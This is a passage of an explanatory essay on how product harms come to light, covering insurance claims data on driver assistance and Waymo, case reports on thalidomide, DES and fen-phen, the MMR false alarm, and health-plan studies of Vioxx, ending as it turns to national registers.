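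Software updates make it harder to tell which cars had a feature at a given time. In a 2017 study of the Tesla Model S, HLDI could not determine each car's software version, so it compared periods before and after features became available. Collision claims were 13% less frequent after an update introduced Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Other features arrived in the same period, so HLDI could not attribute the improvement to Autopilot. Claims data also do not show whether a driver had any of these systems switched on.

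Insurers also control access to much of HLDI's work, which limits other researchers. For example, HLDI's *Collision coverage* (2025) is a public summary of a longer report that only member companies can obtain.

### Swiss Re and Waymo

HLDI's database excludes commercially insured vehicles, so it is unsuitable for studying driverless taxis. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with the driverless-taxi company Waymo on a different comparison. Waymo supplied other people's liability claims over its cars and the miles the cars had driven, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Swiss Re supplied claims for private cars in the same zip codes and an estimate of their mileage. Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims per million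 miles for human drivers. Over the study's 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 12.

The later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent models with modern driver-assistance systems, so older cars in the comparison group explain little of the difference.

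These differences are so large that modest errors seem unlikely to explain them. Waymo can't stop the people its cars hit from making claims, and they have good reason to make them. But the study still depended on Waymo for both the number of claims and the miles driven, which Waymo itself records. Miles are a much fairer denominator than vehicle years for a taxi that may be on the road all day.

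Police reports also show a reduction, though a smaller one than liability claims do. An analysis of 7.1 million Waymo miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries. The difference between the two sources may partly reflect fault. Waymo has reported that its car was stationary in 55% of its crashes, and a driver who hits a stationary car usually has no liability claim to make. In April 2026, IIHS (2026) pointed out to NHTSA that the agency's standing order on driving automation was the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

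### Harms that nobody claims for

Insurance data leave out harm for which nobody files a claim. Drivers may pay for a dent themselves because the repair costs less than the deductible, and some drivers have no insurance. These omissions don't distort a comparison between cars with and without a feature if the same share of crashes goes unclaimed in both groups. If that share is a third, both claim frequencies fall by a third and the relative frequency stays the same.

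The comparison is misleading if the feature itself affects whether people file claims. Sensors make bumpers more expensive to repair, so owners may now claim for minor damage that would once have cost less than the deductible. That would make a sensor-based safety feature look less effective than it is. HLDI's study of Mazdas found that packages of crash avoidance features reduced claims by up to 39%, while the average payment rose. CollisionWeek (2026) attributed the increase to the cost of replacing sensors and to the features eliminating many cheap, low-speed claims.

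Claims also capture only the losses a policy covers, and data from AI liability insurance will have the same limit. Car insurance covers a fairly broad range of losses, including theft. HLDI found that theft losses rose sharply from mid-2020 for Hyundai and Kia models without electronic immobilizers, a problem that a database of crashes would not have shown. Theft rates began to taper off after an anti-theft software upgrade in February 2023.

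Claims data are weakest on rare, severe crashes. Most claims come from low-speed parking-lot incidents, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, and HLDI cautioned that crashes causing serious or fatal injuries have little influence on its results. A feature that prevented many dents but caused a few more deaths would still lower claim frequency. An overall claim frequency can hide harms such as the extra rollovers that Evans associated with antilock brakes. IIHS partly makes up for this by separately publishing driver deaths per registered vehicle. Models with high death rates often have many injury claims as well, but sports cars are an exception.

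## Doctors' case reports: thalidomide, DES and fen-phen

Doctors are better placed than insurers to notice rare, severe harms. A doctor who sees several patients with the same strange condition may discover that they had all been exposed to the same drug, even without knowing how many other people were. Three well-known drug disasters came to light this way. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug for preventing miscarriage, caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it. Fen-phen, a combination of diet pills, damaged heart valves.

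### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as Contergan in 1957. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and advertisements called it "as harmless as a sugar cookie", according to DW. Women in many countries took it for morning sickness. Doctors also handed out free samples, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* concludes that nobody will ever know exactly how many women received it.

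In late 1959, German pediatricians began to see babies with phocomelia, in which limbs are missing or severely shortened. Most had never seen it before and took each case for a rare genetic defect, as Nippert, Edler and Schmidt-Herterich recount in *40 years later*. Germany had no register of malformations that might have shown them the total, so Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, compiled figures for his own city. He found one case among 212,000 births from 1930 to 1955, and eight among 6,420 births between September 1960 and October 1961, a rate roughly 260 times as high. Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that other malformations had not increased, so better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the rise.

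The figures did not show the cause. Lenz visited affected families, often with Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of one of the babies, and advertised in newspapers to find more. At first he did not ask systematically about drugs. Then one mother told him she had taken Contergan while pregnant and had developed nerve problems, which made her worry about the baby. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* dates the turning point to November 11, 1961, when the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned the drug. Lenz went back to the other mothers, asked about Contergan by name, and found 14 who had taken it.

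On November 16, Lenz wrote to Grünenthal that it was "indefensible to wait for a strict scientific proof" and that the company should withdraw the drug at once. Grünenthal had already dismissed complaints about nerve damage in adults, and its representatives resisted until November 26, when the newspaper Welt am Sonntag published Lenz's suspicion and the company agreed to withdraw the drug. Nippert and colleagues attribute the decision largely to the press.

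William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had meanwhile linked thalidomide to birth defects among his own patients. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, a sales representative had convinced him of the drug's value and he had prescribed it liberally. In a short letter to The Lancet, he reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some congenital abnormality. He did not say how many babies he had seen, and he asked whether other readers had noticed the same thing. Lenz (1962) replied in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* that he had seen 52 such cases.

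McBride's letter appeared in The Lancet on December 16, 1961, too late to prompt the British withdrawal. Two weeks earlier, Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain and Australia, had announced that it was withdrawing the drug pending further investigation because of reports from two overseas sources, presumably McBride and Lenz. According to the BBC's *Thalidomide scandal*, McBride had written to the journal in June, so his warning may have gone unpublished for six months.

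People still had thalidomide tablets after the drug was withdrawn. Sales in Australia ended on November 29, according to the Senate Community Affairs Reference Committee, and Distillers warned the Australian government in December. But a writer who published a book on the scandal told the BBC that Australia made a weak and late effort to clear the drug from surgeries and pharmacies, and never got it out of people's homes. The BBC spoke to two survivors who were born after the warning.

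Neither Lenz nor McBride had compared the mothers of affected babies with other mothers. Lenz and Knapp later found that 41 of 46 mothers of children with missing or shortened limbs had taken thalidomide, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture. This figure is not conclusive on its own, because thalidomide was a best-selling drug. If 89% of all pregnant women had taken it, 41 of 46 would be expected even if the drug were harmless. A larger study by Weicker and colleagues, also from 1962, provided a comparison.

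Interviews could also miss users of the drug. A. L. Speirs, a doctor in Stirlingshire, Scotland, asked ten mothers of malformed babies what they had taken, and got vague or negative answers. Their doctors were no more helpful. Speirs then had the prescription records searched and found that eight of the ten had been taking thalidomide, as Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare* reported. Prescription records also avoid a bias in recall. The mother of a disabled child may try harder than other mothers to remember what she took, but the outcome can't affect a prescription written before the birth.

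Further confirmation came when the malformations stopped in late summer 1962, about nine months after the withdrawal, as expected if thalidomide was the cause. By then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, about 40% of whom died before their first birthday. When Grünenthal executives went on trial in Germany in 1968, they still maintained there was no proof that thalidomide had caused the deformities, according to The Sydney Morning Herald. The trial ended in 1970 with a settlement and no verdict.

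### DES

Thalidomide's effects were visible at birth, but those of DES took about two decades to appear. Doctors prescribed DES to women at risk of miscarriage, most often between 1948 and 1955. Between 1966 and 1969, seven women aged 15 to 22 came to the Vincent Memorial Hospital in Boston with adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had never seen this cancer in anyone so young. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Arthur Herbst, one of the doctors, recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*.

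The idea that DES might be responsible came from a patient's family. The James Lind Library credits the mother of one of the women, while the epidemiologist Dick Clapp writes that a patient told her doctor that her mother had taken DES, and that this led the other doctors to ask their own patients.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the vagina*, added an eighth patient and, unlike Lenz and McBride, a control group. For each patient they selected four comparable women without the cancer, making 32 controls. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the controls' mothers had. This case-control study was tiny, and its odds ratio can't be calculated in the usual way because that would mean dividing by zero. But in seven of the matched groups of five, exactly one mother had taken DES, and each time it was the patient's. If the drug had nothing to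 do with the cancer, the probability of this would be one in 5⁷, or one in 78,125.

Confounding was a more serious objection. Doctors gave DES to women with difficult pregnancies, and bleeding during pregnancy also appeared to be associated with the cancer, so the difficulties might have caused it instead of the drug. But difficult pregnancies were not new, so they could not easily explain a cancer that apparently was new in young women. The patients were born between about 1944 and 1954, roughly when DES was becoming popular.

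The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy in 1971, the year the study appeared, according to *Health risks and effects of prenatal exposure* (1983). Herbst (1972) reported histories from the mothers of 66 patients. Forty-nine of the mothers had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken an unidentified drug, and eight had no such history. Some of the eight may have forgotten taking a drug, or the cancer may occasionally occur without DES.

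These studies could not reveal the risk to an exposed daughter. Doctors at first feared that it was high. A registry of cases later put it at about one in 1,000 up to the age of 34, according to *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989). An obstetrician who had given DES to the mothers of 200 girls would probably never have heard of a case, even after following them all for three decades, so the pattern could emerge only at a hospital that treated the daughters.

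### Fen-phen

Fen-phen combined two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each drug for short-term use, but never the combination. American doctors nevertheless wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 1996.

In May of that year, a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota was repairing a 41-year-old woman's heart valve and noticed that it was glistening white. Ergotamine, which is mainly a migraine drug, can have this effect. She had never taken it, but she had taken fen-phen for 25 months. A Mayo surgeon asked the clinic's pharmacy whether anyone had linked the diet drugs to valve problems and was told that no one had, according to a New York Times article that Dartmouth reproduces.

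*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) describes how further cases turned up over the next year. In January 1997, a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, contacted Mayo with the same question. Echocardiogram (heart ultrasound) technicians at his hospital had identified 12 patients with unusual-looking valves, and their records showed that all 12 had taken fen-phen. Coincidence would be a very unlikely explanation if the technicians didn't already suspect the pills. Even if a third of such women in Fargo were taking the drugs, which is surely too high an estimate, the chance that 12 women picked only for their valves would all be users is one in 3¹², or about one in 530,000. In April, a Mayo cardiologist who knew nothing of the earlier cases saw another patient and asked a colleague about the same connection.

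The two hospitals eventually had 24 cases, all women, with an average age of 44. All had leaking valves, and five had needed surgery. There was no control group, and only one woman had an earlier echocardiogram showing that her valves had once been normal. Connolly and colleagues nonetheless argued that chance was unlikely, because such disease is rare before 50 and the valves looked so unusual. They proposed that the drug caused the damage through serotonin, because fenfluramine alters how the body handles serotonin and the damage was indistinguishable from that found in patients with carcinoid disease, whose tumors raise serotonin in the blood.

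The cases became public on July 8, 1997, seven weeks before the paper's formal publication. The FDA, which by then knew of 33 patients, issued an advisory that day and wrote to 700,000 doctors and institutions to ask for reports of other cases. It had about 100 reports by the end of August and 144 by the end of September. Use of the combination fell by about 40% after the July warnings, according to an FDA update.

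All 24 women had taken both fenfluramine and phentermine, so their cases could not show which drug was responsible. The new reports helped to identify it. CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) describes 113 reports that met the FDA's definition of valve disease. In 18 of them, the patient had taken fenfluramine or its close relative dexfenfluramine without phentermine. None of the 113 patients had taken phentermine alone.

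Meanwhile, doctors in five places had performed echocardiograms on patients who had taken the drugs but had no obvious heart problems. Of 284 patients, 32.8% had valve disease, compared with an expected 5% or less. Doctors could hear a murmur with a stethoscope in only 17% of those affected. On September 15, ten weeks after the first announcement, the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine at the FDA's request, while phentermine stayed on the market.

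The surveys had flaws. Several used convenience samples, and the 5% figure came from other studies of the general population, because nobody had yet reported results for obese people who had not taken the drugs. Among patients with less than three months' recorded use, 22% already had valve disease. The drugs may have acted quickly, or some patients may have taken them earlier at another clinic, as the CDC suggested. The surveys may also have counted leaks that the population studies would have ignored. But only a very large error could turn 5% into 33%, and all five surveys found at least 30%.

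The surveys also suggest how few cases the doctors' reports had captured. The CDC estimated that between 1.2 million and 4.7 million Americans had taken the drugs. The range is wide because the agency had only prescription counts and had to assume how long people stayed on the pills. If a third of the lower number had valve disease, that would be about 400,000 people, compared with the 144 reports the FDA had. This figure is rough, because the surveyed patients may not have been typical.

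### Why a few cases were enough

A case count means little without a denominator unless the expected count is close to zero. Lenz did not know how many of the 6,420 Hamburg mothers had taken thalidomide, but the risk was enormous whatever the number. If all of them had taken it, their babies would have had about 260 times the old rate of phocomelia. If only a tenth had, and they accounted for all eight cases, the relative risk would have been about 2,600.

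Doctors can also spot a somewhat more common outcome if it is distinctive. Leaking heart valves are a familiar problem, but doctors rarely saw glistening white ones in women in their forties. The valves' appearance let doctors distinguish these patients from others with valve disease before learning that they had taken fen-phen.

Someone also has to find out about the exposure. Patients could often name the product, but many did so only when a doctor asked about it specifically. A pill taken daily for months is easier to remember than a drug taken two decades earlier, and prescription records helped when memory failed.

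The cases also have to reach the same person for anyone to notice a pattern. The German pediatricians who blamed genetics were seeing isolated cases. McBride had both prescribed thalidomide and delivered the babies, and the Mayo Clinic attracted unusual cases from elsewhere. Irène Frachon, a French lung specialist, later became suspicious of the diabetes drug Mediator after seeing valve disease among her own patients.

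### A false alarm: the MMR vaccine

Case reports can mislead badly when nearly everyone has been exposed to the suspected cause. In a February 1998 paper in The Lancet, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues at the Royal Free Hospital in London described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of the symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The paper stated that it had not proved an association, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines in place of the combined one.

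Around nine in ten British children received the MMR vaccine, usually soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice the first signs of autism in the following year. Even if the vaccine was harmless, any clinic for autistic children would therefore have seen many whose symptoms began shortly after vaccination. Parents who suspect the vaccine may also misremember the first symptoms as starting closer to the vaccination than they did.

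A proper comparison came four years later, in 2002, when Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a cohort study of all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. The risk of autism in vaccinated children was 0.92 times the risk in unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). Other large studies also found no link.

By then many parents had lost confidence in the vaccine. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008.

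Wakefield's evidence was independent of the vaccine's manufacturers, but he was not impartial. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing a case against the manufacturers. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found in 2010 that he had acted dishonestly, and The Lancet retracted the paper that year.

McBride was right about thalidomide, but in 1993 The Independent reported that he was guilty of medical fraud over experiments with another anti-nausea drug.

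### Harms that look like ordinary illness

Doctors are likely to miss the harm when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common. If 1.5% of babies have some abnormality without thalidomide, which was McBride's figure, about 96 of the 6,420 Hamburg babies would have had one anyway. If the drug had caused eight more cases of the usual kinds, instead of eight cases of phocomelia, the total would have been about 104. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so Lenz would have had no reason to investigate.

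A single practice has even less evidence. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on a drug that doubles their risk of a heart attack from 1% a year to 2%. The doctor should expect two heart attacks a year instead of one, but would see two or more in about one year in four even if the drug had no effect. Each patient who had a heart attack would probably also have another risk factor that could explain it, such as age or smoking. If a million patients took the drug, it would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year, but no doctor would see more than a few of them. Psychiatrists who report delusions in chatbot users face a similar difficulty, because people also develop delusions without chatbots.

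## Health-plan records and the heart risks of Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, mainly for arthritis. About 20 million people reportedly took it, and it raised their risk of a heart attack. Because heart attacks are common, individual doctors were unlikely to notice the increase. Academic researchers could look for it in health-plan records, which show the drugs each member collected and any hospital stays that followed. Their studies strengthened the case against Vioxx, but Merck withdrew the drug because of one of its own trials.

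### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was one of the COX-2 inhibitors, which drug companies developed to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen. Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who took one of the two drugs for a median of nine months. In November 2000, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* that Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems. But 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen.

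The paper presented this as a reduction in heart attacks among patients on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The argument had some basis, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together, while Vioxx does not.

The paper also omitted three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. At least two of its authors knew about them four and a half months before publication, according to the journal's editors in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The corrected count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, in groups of almost equal size. Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain all of that difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey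 and colleagues, 2004) combined the observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it prevented about one in seven. At that rate, the Vioxx group would have had about five heart attacks, rather than 20, on a drug that had no effect on the heart.

None of the doctors treating these patients could have seen the pattern. The trial had 24 heart attacks across 301 centers, so at least 277 centers had none.

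Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label did not change until April 2002, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). Even then, the new information did not go in the "Warnings" section.

### Tennessee Medicaid and two state drug programs

Wayne Ray and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested Merck's explanation with records from Tennessee's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance to people with low incomes. They carried out a cohort study of more than 375,000 people aged 50 to 84, including 24,132 who took Vioxx and 202,916 who took no anti-inflammatory drug. They counted hospital admissions for heart attacks and deaths from coronary heart disease. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Linked to Increased Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (2002) gives these results:

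| Drug | Cases | Cases per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 190 | 11.6 |
| Naproxen | 245 | 11.6 |
| Celecoxib | 74 | 13.1 |
| Vioxx, up to 25 mg a day | 55 | 13.6 |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg a day | 13 | 21.0 |

Naproxen users did no better than ibuprofen users, which counted against Merck's explanation. People on high doses of Vioxx had a 70% higher risk than people who took none of these drugs. Merck recommended no more than 25 mg a day for long-term use, but about one in six American prescriptions was for a higher dose. However, the high-dose result was based on only 13 cases, and the study gave little sign of harm at the usual dose.

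Another study, by Mamdani and colleagues in 2003, found no increase in heart attacks among Vioxx users, but it did not examine high doses separately.

Solomon, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2004), in *Relationship between selective cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitors and acute myocardial infarction in older adults*, did find a higher risk of heart attack at the usual dose of Vioxx. Their case-control study used records of people aged 65 or over who got their medicines through two state programs. It compared 10,895 heart attack patients with four controls each, matched by age, sex and date. The odds of a heart attack were 24% higher with Vioxx than with celecoxib, a rival COX-2 inhibitor that Pfizer sold as Celebrex (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%). The increase was 21% at doses up to 25 mg and 70% at higher doses. Vioxx users had 14% higher odds than people who took no anti-inflammatory drug, a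 result on the edge of statistical significance.

Merck had paid for this study and agreed to its design. Just before publication, it made Carolyn Cannuscio, a Merck epidemiologist and co-author, take her name off the paper, and it then criticized the findings. A Merck spokeswoman confirmed this in CBS News' *Merck Tried To Quash Vioxx Study*. She said that the data did not support the conclusions and that Cannuscio had agreed with the decision. The study was still published, using records that Merck did not own.

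### The Kaiser Permanente study, step by step

After VIGOR, David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety worried that even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands of people if millions took the drug, as he explained in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. He arranged a study with Kaiser Permanente, which provides both insurance and medical care to more than 6 million Californians. Kaiser had computer files of its members' prescriptions, hospital admissions and laboratory tests, and regularly added causes of death from state death certificates. Joining records about the same person from separate databases is called *record linkage*. Adding the death certificates was important because many people with heart disease die suddenly without reaching a hospital, so hospital records would miss their deaths.

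Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, first assembled a cohort of 1,394,764 adults who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory drug between 1999 and 2001. Everyone in it had belonged to the health plan for at least a year beforehand, so the researchers knew something about their earlier health. The researchers excluded people with cancer, organ failure and some other serious illnesses. Of the cohort, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken celecoxib.

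The researchers then looked for everyone in the cohort who had been admitted with a heart attack or had died suddenly from heart disease, and found 8,143 cases. Blood tests confirmed the diagnosis in 87% of the patients admitted to hospital.

For each case, the researchers randomly chose up to four controls of the same sex and birth year, from the same part of California, who had not had a heart attack by the date of the case's event. Using the same date matters because Vioxx was new and its popularity was changing, so a control from a year earlier would have been less likely to take it. A control who later had a heart attack could become a case.

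This is a *nested case-control study*, a case-control study inside a cohort. Its controls come from the same population as its cases, which is hard to guarantee when researchers recruit controls separately. The design also reduced the number of histories to examine in detail from 1.4 million to about 40,000. Graham and colleagues noticed that tablet strength was a poor guide to dose, because some patients took two 25 mg tablets a day and others cut 50 mg tablets in half. With fewer histories to examine, four of the researchers were able to read through the Vioxx users' prescription records and correct the doses, without knowing who had had a heart attack.

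Finally, the researchers worked out who had been taking what. They classed people as current users if their last prescription would have lasted until the date of the event, and as *remote users* if it had run out more than 60 days earlier. They compared Vioxx users both with remote users of any anti-inflammatory drug and with current users of celecoxib. The results for the second comparison were as follows:

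| Current drug | Cases | Controls | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 1 | (comparison group) |
| Vioxx, up to 25 mg a day | 58 | 188 | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |
| Vioxx, all doses | 68 | 196 | 1.59 | 1.10 to 2.32 |

High doses of Vioxx stand out even in the raw counts. Among celecoxib users, controls outnumbered cases by about four to one, as expected from how the researchers chose them, but among high-dose Vioxx users there were more cases than controls. However, the cases and controls included only 18 high-dose Vioxx users, even though the health plan had 6 million members.

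Naproxen again failed to protect anyone. Its users had slightly higher odds of a heart attack than remote users (odds ratio 1.14).

### Confounding

Merck dismissed the outside studies as flawed each time researchers presented them, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004). Confounding was a real possibility. Patients in VIGOR were assigned to Vioxx at random, but in ordinary practice doctors may have given it to older and sicker patients because it was supposed to be gentle on the stomach. In the Kaiser study, controls taking Vioxx were 72 years old on average, while those taking ibuprofen were 67.

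One answer to this problem was to compare Vioxx with celecoxib, because doctors prescribed both drugs for much the same reasons. The celecoxib controls were 73 on average, and 6% had been in hospital for heart or circulatory disease in the previous year, compared with 3% of the Vioxx controls. Graham and colleagues adjusted for this with a risk score based on each person's earlier admissions and heart medicines. The adjustment raised the odds ratio for Vioxx from 1.32 to 1.59, so the recorded differences between the patients had made the risk from Vioxx look smaller.

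The files did not reliably show who smoked, who took aspirin or whose parents had had heart attacks. The researchers therefore telephoned a random sample of the controls, and 817 of them responded. Among Vioxx users, 7% smoked, compared with 9% of celecoxib users, and the groups did not differ significantly in aspirin use or family history either. Only 81 Vioxx users took part, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. But if smoking tripled the risk of a heart attack, about 44% of Vioxx users would have had to smoke for smoking alone to produce an odds ratio of 1.59.

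Comparing Vioxx with celecoxib may have exaggerated the risk of Vioxx. Celecoxib users had about 16% lower odds of a heart attack than remote users, although this could have been chance. But in December 2004, the National Cancer Institute halted a randomized trial in which people on 400 mg of celecoxib a day had 2.5 times the normal risk of heart attack and stroke. Perhaps Kaiser's patients took lower doses. The comparison would have exaggerated the risk if the adjustments missed something that made celecoxib users look healthier than they were.

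Compared with remote users, Vioxx users had an odds ratio of 1.34, with a confidence interval (0.98 to 1.82) that just included no effect. At high doses the odds ratio was 3.00 and statistically significant. On their own, the records gave fairly good evidence of harm at high doses and weaker evidence at the usual dose, where the increase of 20% to 50% was small enough that confounding could have produced it. The case was stronger when combined with VIGOR, because randomization made confounding an unlikely explanation for that trial's results.

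### Where the figure of 88,000 to 140,000 comes from

Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This is the best-known number in the Kaiser paper, but it is based almost entirely on data from outside Kaiser's records. They started from 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. They took the relative risks from Merck's trials (5 for high doses and 2 for the standard dose) and the normal rate of heart attacks, 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 people a year, from earlier studies of people on anti-inflammatory drugs.

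Their answer implies that each prescription lasted about 25 days, for a total of 7.3 million years of use. At the lower normal rate, high-dose users would have had about 10,200 heart attacks without Vioxx. A relative risk of 5 adds four times that number, or about 40,600. Standard-dose users would have had about 47,600 without Vioxx, and a relative risk of 2 adds the same number. The total is about 88,000 extra heart attacks. The higher normal rate gives roughly 140,000.

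The estimate depends most on the relative risks. With the Kaiser study's relative risks of 3.00 and 1.23, measured against remote users, the same calculation gives about 31,000 to 49,000. An earlier version of the study put the number at 27,785, based on 92.8 million prescriptions, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). Graham told the Senate that this figure was extremely conservative and that the trials gave a more realistic range. Randomized trials measure relative risk more reliably, but their patients took the drug steadily for months or years, and many people prescribed a painkiller do not. The true number is probably in the tens of thousands, but it can't be estimated much more precisely.

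### The dispute inside the FDA

Graham planned to present his results at a conference in France in August 2004 and conclude that doctors should not prescribe high doses. He said managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting. The head of the office that approves new drugs suggested in an e-mail that he change his conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning about high doses. In September, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

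According to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*, Graham's supervisors called the results "too preliminary". They recommended that he submit them to a journal for peer review first, or present them alongside a different FDA opinion.

The supervisors were partly right, because the early version contained mistakes. In his memo of September 30, 2004, which *Drug Recalls* reprints, Graham estimated the risk at 3.7 times that of celecoxib for high doses and 1.5 times for the standard dose. He and his colleagues later found that they had misapplied their own enrollment rules, and they removed 56 cases and 1,300 controls. But this only changed the figures to 3.58 and 1.47. The e-mail is harder to defend, since the FDA's plans for a warning did not affect whether the findings were right.

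*The Lancet* had accepted the paper by November, but Graham asked the journal to hold it back, saying his superiors had threatened to dismiss him. The FDA agreed to publication in January 2005, almost four months after Vioxx left the market.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004 because of results from its own randomized trial, APPROVe, which it had designed to test whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,586 patients who took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other events involving blood clots affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Because the control group took a placebo, naproxen could not explain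 the difference this time, and 25 mg was a dose that Merck recommended. Merck's chief executive said the company had acted within four days of learning the results, according to News On 6.

Merck had never run a trial to settle the question VIGOR raised about Vioxx's heart risks. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, wrote that the discovery of those risks came "only by happenstance".

A separate trial may not have been needed. Jüni and colleagues pooled the randomized trials of Vioxx and found that by the end of 2000 they already showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with placebo or other painkillers. Bresalier and colleagues, several of whom worked for Merck, pointed out that other pooled analyses had found no significant difference between Vioxx and placebo, or between Vioxx and painkillers other than naproxen.

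The trial and the health-plan records disagreed about when the risk appeared. In APPROVe, the two groups had similar rates of these events for the first 18 months. Solomon and colleagues found a higher risk in the first 90 days but not afterwards. Graham and colleagues argued that APPROVe had too few early events to show a difference. That is plausible, and Solomon's study may likewise have had too few events among longer-term users. The timing mattered because many patients took Vioxx only for a short time.

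By September 2004, the outside studies had largely discredited the naproxen explanation and had found signs of harm in ordinary patients, including some on the usual dose. These findings had not led Merck to withdraw the drug or the FDA to restrict it. The only label change came six months before Ray's study of Vioxx appeared, so it can't have been a response to that study. Two million people were still taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it.

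Graham blamed a belief within the FDA that only randomized trials gave useful information. He also criticized the agency for treating a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain it was not. For rare uses such as high-dose Vioxx, even data from a health plan with 6 million members could barely meet that standard.

The outside studies were also slow. Graham's took nearly three years, and the records he used ended in December 2001. The FDA later created Sentinel, a standing network for searching health-insurance records, to try to get such results sooner.

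## National registers: the ASR hip, Pandemrix and Mediator

Kaiser Permanente's files covered only its own members, and Graham's comparison included just 18 people on high doses of Vioxx. A national register aims to include everyone in a country who has had a particular operation, vaccine or diagnosis. Researchers using one don't have to worry whether their patients are typical, and they get a denominator without asking the manufacturer for sales figures.

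Some countries also give every resident an identity number for life. Researchers can use it to link a vaccination at a local clinic to a diagnosis in a distant hospital years later. Like the prescription records in the thalidomide case, these records do not depend on anyone's memory.

Staff who routinely compare every product in a register can find a harm that nobody suspects. Australia's joint replacement registry found the faulty ASR artificial hip this way. Finland and France also had good national records, but nobody used Finland's to check the Pandemrix vaccine, or France's to check the diabetes drug Mediator, until doctors had noticed unusual cases.

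### The ASR hip

Australia's orthopedic surgeons run the registry through their professional association. The government pays for it with a levy on device suppliers, who do not control the data. The registry has covered the whole country since 2002, and its staff check hospitals' reports against health-department records, so it misses very few hip operations, according to *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*.

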